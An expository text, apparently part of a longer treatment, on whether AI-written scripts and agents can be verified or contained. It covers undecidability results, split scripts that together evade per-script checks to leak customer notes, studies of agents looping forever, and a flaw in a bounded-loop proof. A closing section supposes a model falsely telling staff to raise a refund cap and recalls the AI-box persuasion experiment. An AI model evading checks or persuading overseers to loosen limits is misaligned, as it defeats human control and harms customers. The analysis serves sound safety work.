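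The proof represents a Turing machine's run as a database that records the machine's state, head position and tape contents at each moment. A single sentence states that the run starts correctly, that each moment follows from the previous one by the machine's rules, and that the machine halts. This sentence is true in some finite database if and only if the machine halts. An algorithm that could recognise when a sentence is false in every finite database would therefore solve the halting problem.

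A host can find a violation by searching larger and larger databases, but has no general method for confirming that none exists. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that nobody can certify an AI for all possible finite hardware configurations, even if the AI halts on each one.

He concedes, however, that a host can check any single finite system by exhaustive search. A host normally runs an AI on particular hardware, and if it sets a maximum memory size, there are only finitely many configurations, so it could in principle check them all. The theorem also does not prevent proofs that a program obeys a particular rule. For example, the invariant for `paid` and `left` showed that one script never refunds more than 100 in total, however many orders the record contains.

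The obstacle to checking a single finite system is its size. Gumbau Mezquita gives the example of chess, which is finite but has about 10⁴⁴ positions. He proves that checking a fixed finite system is PSPACE-hard in the worst case. He also says that if P and PSPACE are different, every method takes at least exponential time, but that assumption rules out only polynomial-time methods.

He also argues that checking one system is not enough because an AI that modifies itself may turn into a system that nobody has checked. He claims that no algorithm can tell whether a system known to be safe will still be safe after its next modification. His own example contradicts this claim. It defines a program as safe if it gives a result on every input, but the modified program gives a result on no input except possibly 0. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe, so an algorithm that always predicts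 "unsafe" is always right.

The claim is true for other modifications. Suppose a modification replaces every e-mail in a script with a refund of 101. A script that obeyed the refund cap will still obey it only if it never sends mail, and whether a script ever sends mail is undecidable even for scripts that always halt. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that his result may not apply if the host permits only a small, fixed set of modifications. The host would then be restricting modifications just as it can restrict scripts, and the AI would lose some of its ability to improve itself.

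One of his statements about restricted languages is wrong. He writes that a system becomes Turing-complete as soon as it has iterated multiplication, but LOOP can multiply repeatedly:

```
P = 1
LOOP N
    P = P * X
END
```

This program computes X to the power of N, where the multiplication is shorthand for a few loops. Every LOOP program halts, so LOOP is not Turing-complete. A Turing-complete language also needs loops whose number of rounds isn't fixed in advance. His reason is therefore wrong, but his warning is still right because multiplication does make programs hard to verify, as the undecidable polynomial equations showed.

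### Running a halting script again and again

The shop's server runs scripts in its own loop. If it also saves data between runs, the scripts and the server together can compute anything computable, even if each script is very simple.

To prove this, let M again be any program in the two-instruction register language. The saved state contains M's registers and the number of the line that M executes next. This script carries out one instruction:

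```
def step(state):
    if state.line == 4:
        if state.R == 0:
            state.line = 7
        else:
            state.R = state.R - 1
            state.line = 5
    elif state.line == 5:
        ...
    return state
```

There is one such case for every line of M. The script has no loops and always finishes after a few operations. The host runs it repeatedly:

```
state = start
while state.line != "halt":
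    state = step(state)
```

After k rounds, the saved state matches M's state after k instructions. The whole system therefore computes whatever M computes, and runs forever if M does. M could be any program, so the system is Turing-complete. The proof requires that the saved numbers can grow without limit and that the host never stops the loop. The system has finitely many states if its storage is fixed. It always halts if the number of rounds is fixed, but if that number can grow with the input, the argument about `slow_leak` applies.

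Checking each script separately is also not enough to enforce the mail rule. Suppose the shop receives these two scripts:

```
def monday(request):
    save(read_record(request.customer).notes)

def tuesday(request):
    send_mail(request.address, load())
```

Both scripts pass the check from the section on finite-state programs, because `monday` sends no mail and `tuesday` reads no record, but together they send out the customer's private notes. The shop can prevent this by keeping the rule automaton's state between runs. The automaton is then still in `seen` on Tuesday, so the host refuses the e-mail. The host would also refuse every later e-mail, including harmless ones, so labels on the saved data, like those in SPA, would be more practical.

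Some rules enforced on single scripts do hold for the whole system. Suppose the shop saves `paid` and `left` for each customer, and accepts a script only if a solver proves that it keeps `left` at 0 or more and `paid + left` at 100. If both conditions hold at the start, they hold after every run, however many scripts the shop accepts, provided that scripts can change `paid` and `left` only through the checked code. No customer can then receive more than 100, even though the system can compute anything.

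### Agents that do not stop

An AI agent works like the server's loop. The model writes a script, the host runs it, and the model reads the result before writing the next one. If the model wrote `step` each time, the agent would simulate M, even if the host accepted only LOOP scripts. Real agents write different scripts each round, so the later ones don't yet exist when the host checks the first. A planning language can fix all the steps for one request in advance, but an agent that saves results can continue its work in the next request.

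*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for finding agents that might repeat model or tool calls forever. The tool reads an agent's source code, finds every path that can lead back to an earlier step, and checks whether a fixed limit applies to that path. The researchers ran it on 6,549 agent projects from GitHub. It found 340 candidates, a language model helped reduce these to 74, and the researchers confirmed 68 of them in 47 projects.

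One confirmed case is in the bisheng project. Its code calls a model, adds the model's web search request and the search's arguments to the conversation, and calls the model again. This repeats until the model stops requesting searches. The code contains a `break`, but it exits only an inner loop. Each round costs more than the last because the conversation keeps growing.

Frameworks for building agents usually offer a limit on the number of turns, but developers may leave it out, switch it off or put it in the wrong place. For example, if an agent may take at most 20 turns, but another program restarts it whenever its answer is unsatisfactory, the limit doesn't stop the restarts.

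A host that checks scripts can create the same problem. The code in a project called LiteRAG requests plans from a model until one passes the parser and a later check, with no limit on attempts. Unlimited retries were the most common pattern in the study, accounting for 17 of the 68 cases. A shop that returns every rejected script to the model for correction therefore also needs to limit the number of corrections, however restricted its scripting language is.

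The 47 projects are about 0.7% of those examined. The true share could be higher, because the tool covers only loops that are visible in the source code and the researchers did not review every project by hand. They confirmed the cases by reading code, so the study shows that these agents could run forever but does not measure how often they do.

Liu (2026), in *λ_A*, builds the limit into a small formal language for describing agents. A loop in this language has the form fixₙ, where n is the number of rounds it has left:

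```
fix₀ applied to v:   return v
fixₙ applied to v:   run the loop's body on v;
                     if the body calls the loop again, use fixₙ₋₁
```

Liu proves that such a loop stops after at most n rounds if every call to a model or tool returns. The proof is an induction on n, like the ones for other halting languages. One example is a coding agent with a limit of 20 steps, and Liu calculates that a run costs at most 20 cents if each model call costs one cent.

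But the proof assumes that the body calls the loop at most once per round, and the rules do not require this. Suppose the body calls a model and then calls the loop twice, passing the result of one call to the other. With n = 20, the agent still stops, but only after 2²⁰ − 1 rounds, or 1,048,575 model calls, which cost $10,485.75. This gap does not affect ordinary agents that take one action after another, but it could affect an agent that splits each task in two and gives both halves to copies of itself.

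Liu also wrote a tool that checks agents' configuration files for mistakes, such as giving an agent no way to finish. When the tool read only these files, about 54% of its warnings were correct. This rose to 96–100% on smaller samples when it also read the Python code, because many projects define part of an agent's behaviour there. To know whether an agent stops, a host has to examine all the code that can restart it, including any scheduler that starts a new run with the old files.

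### Harm without a loop

A script can do harm in a single line:

```
def reply(request):
    send_mail(request.address, "To get your refund, reply with your card number.")
```

This script halts, takes almost no time, reads no private record and issues no refund, so it passes the first four of the shop's five checks. Only the fifth, the comparison with an approved script, would stop it. The shop could instead make the e-mail tool accept only texts from an approved list, which would work for scripts in any language.

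Text addressed to the shop's own staff can also do harm. A model might report, "The refund tool is rejecting valid claims. Please raise the cap to 1,000." No analysis of the script can show whether this is true. If an employee believes it and raises the cap, every later script can issue refunds of up to 1,000 and still pass the check.

Alfonseca and colleagues discuss this danger for an AI that can only answer questions. They cite an experiment by Eliezer Yudkowsky in which a person played a confined AI and tried to talk a gatekeeper into releasing it. It had only a few trials, and the participants kept the conversations secret, so it is weak evidence of how persuasive an AI would be. Alfonseca and colleagues also mention Roman Yampolskiy's proposal to let the AI answer only yes or no. This leaves much less room for persuasion, but a single false "yes" can still be dangerous if the question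 is whether a program is safe to run.

The argument that containment is impossible and the proposal for AI that always halts both rest on the assumption that harmful or acceptable behaviour has been precisely defined. A number may be enough to define an acceptable refund, but the definition of an acceptable e-mail would have to cover how the reader will respond, which depends on what that person already knows and believes.
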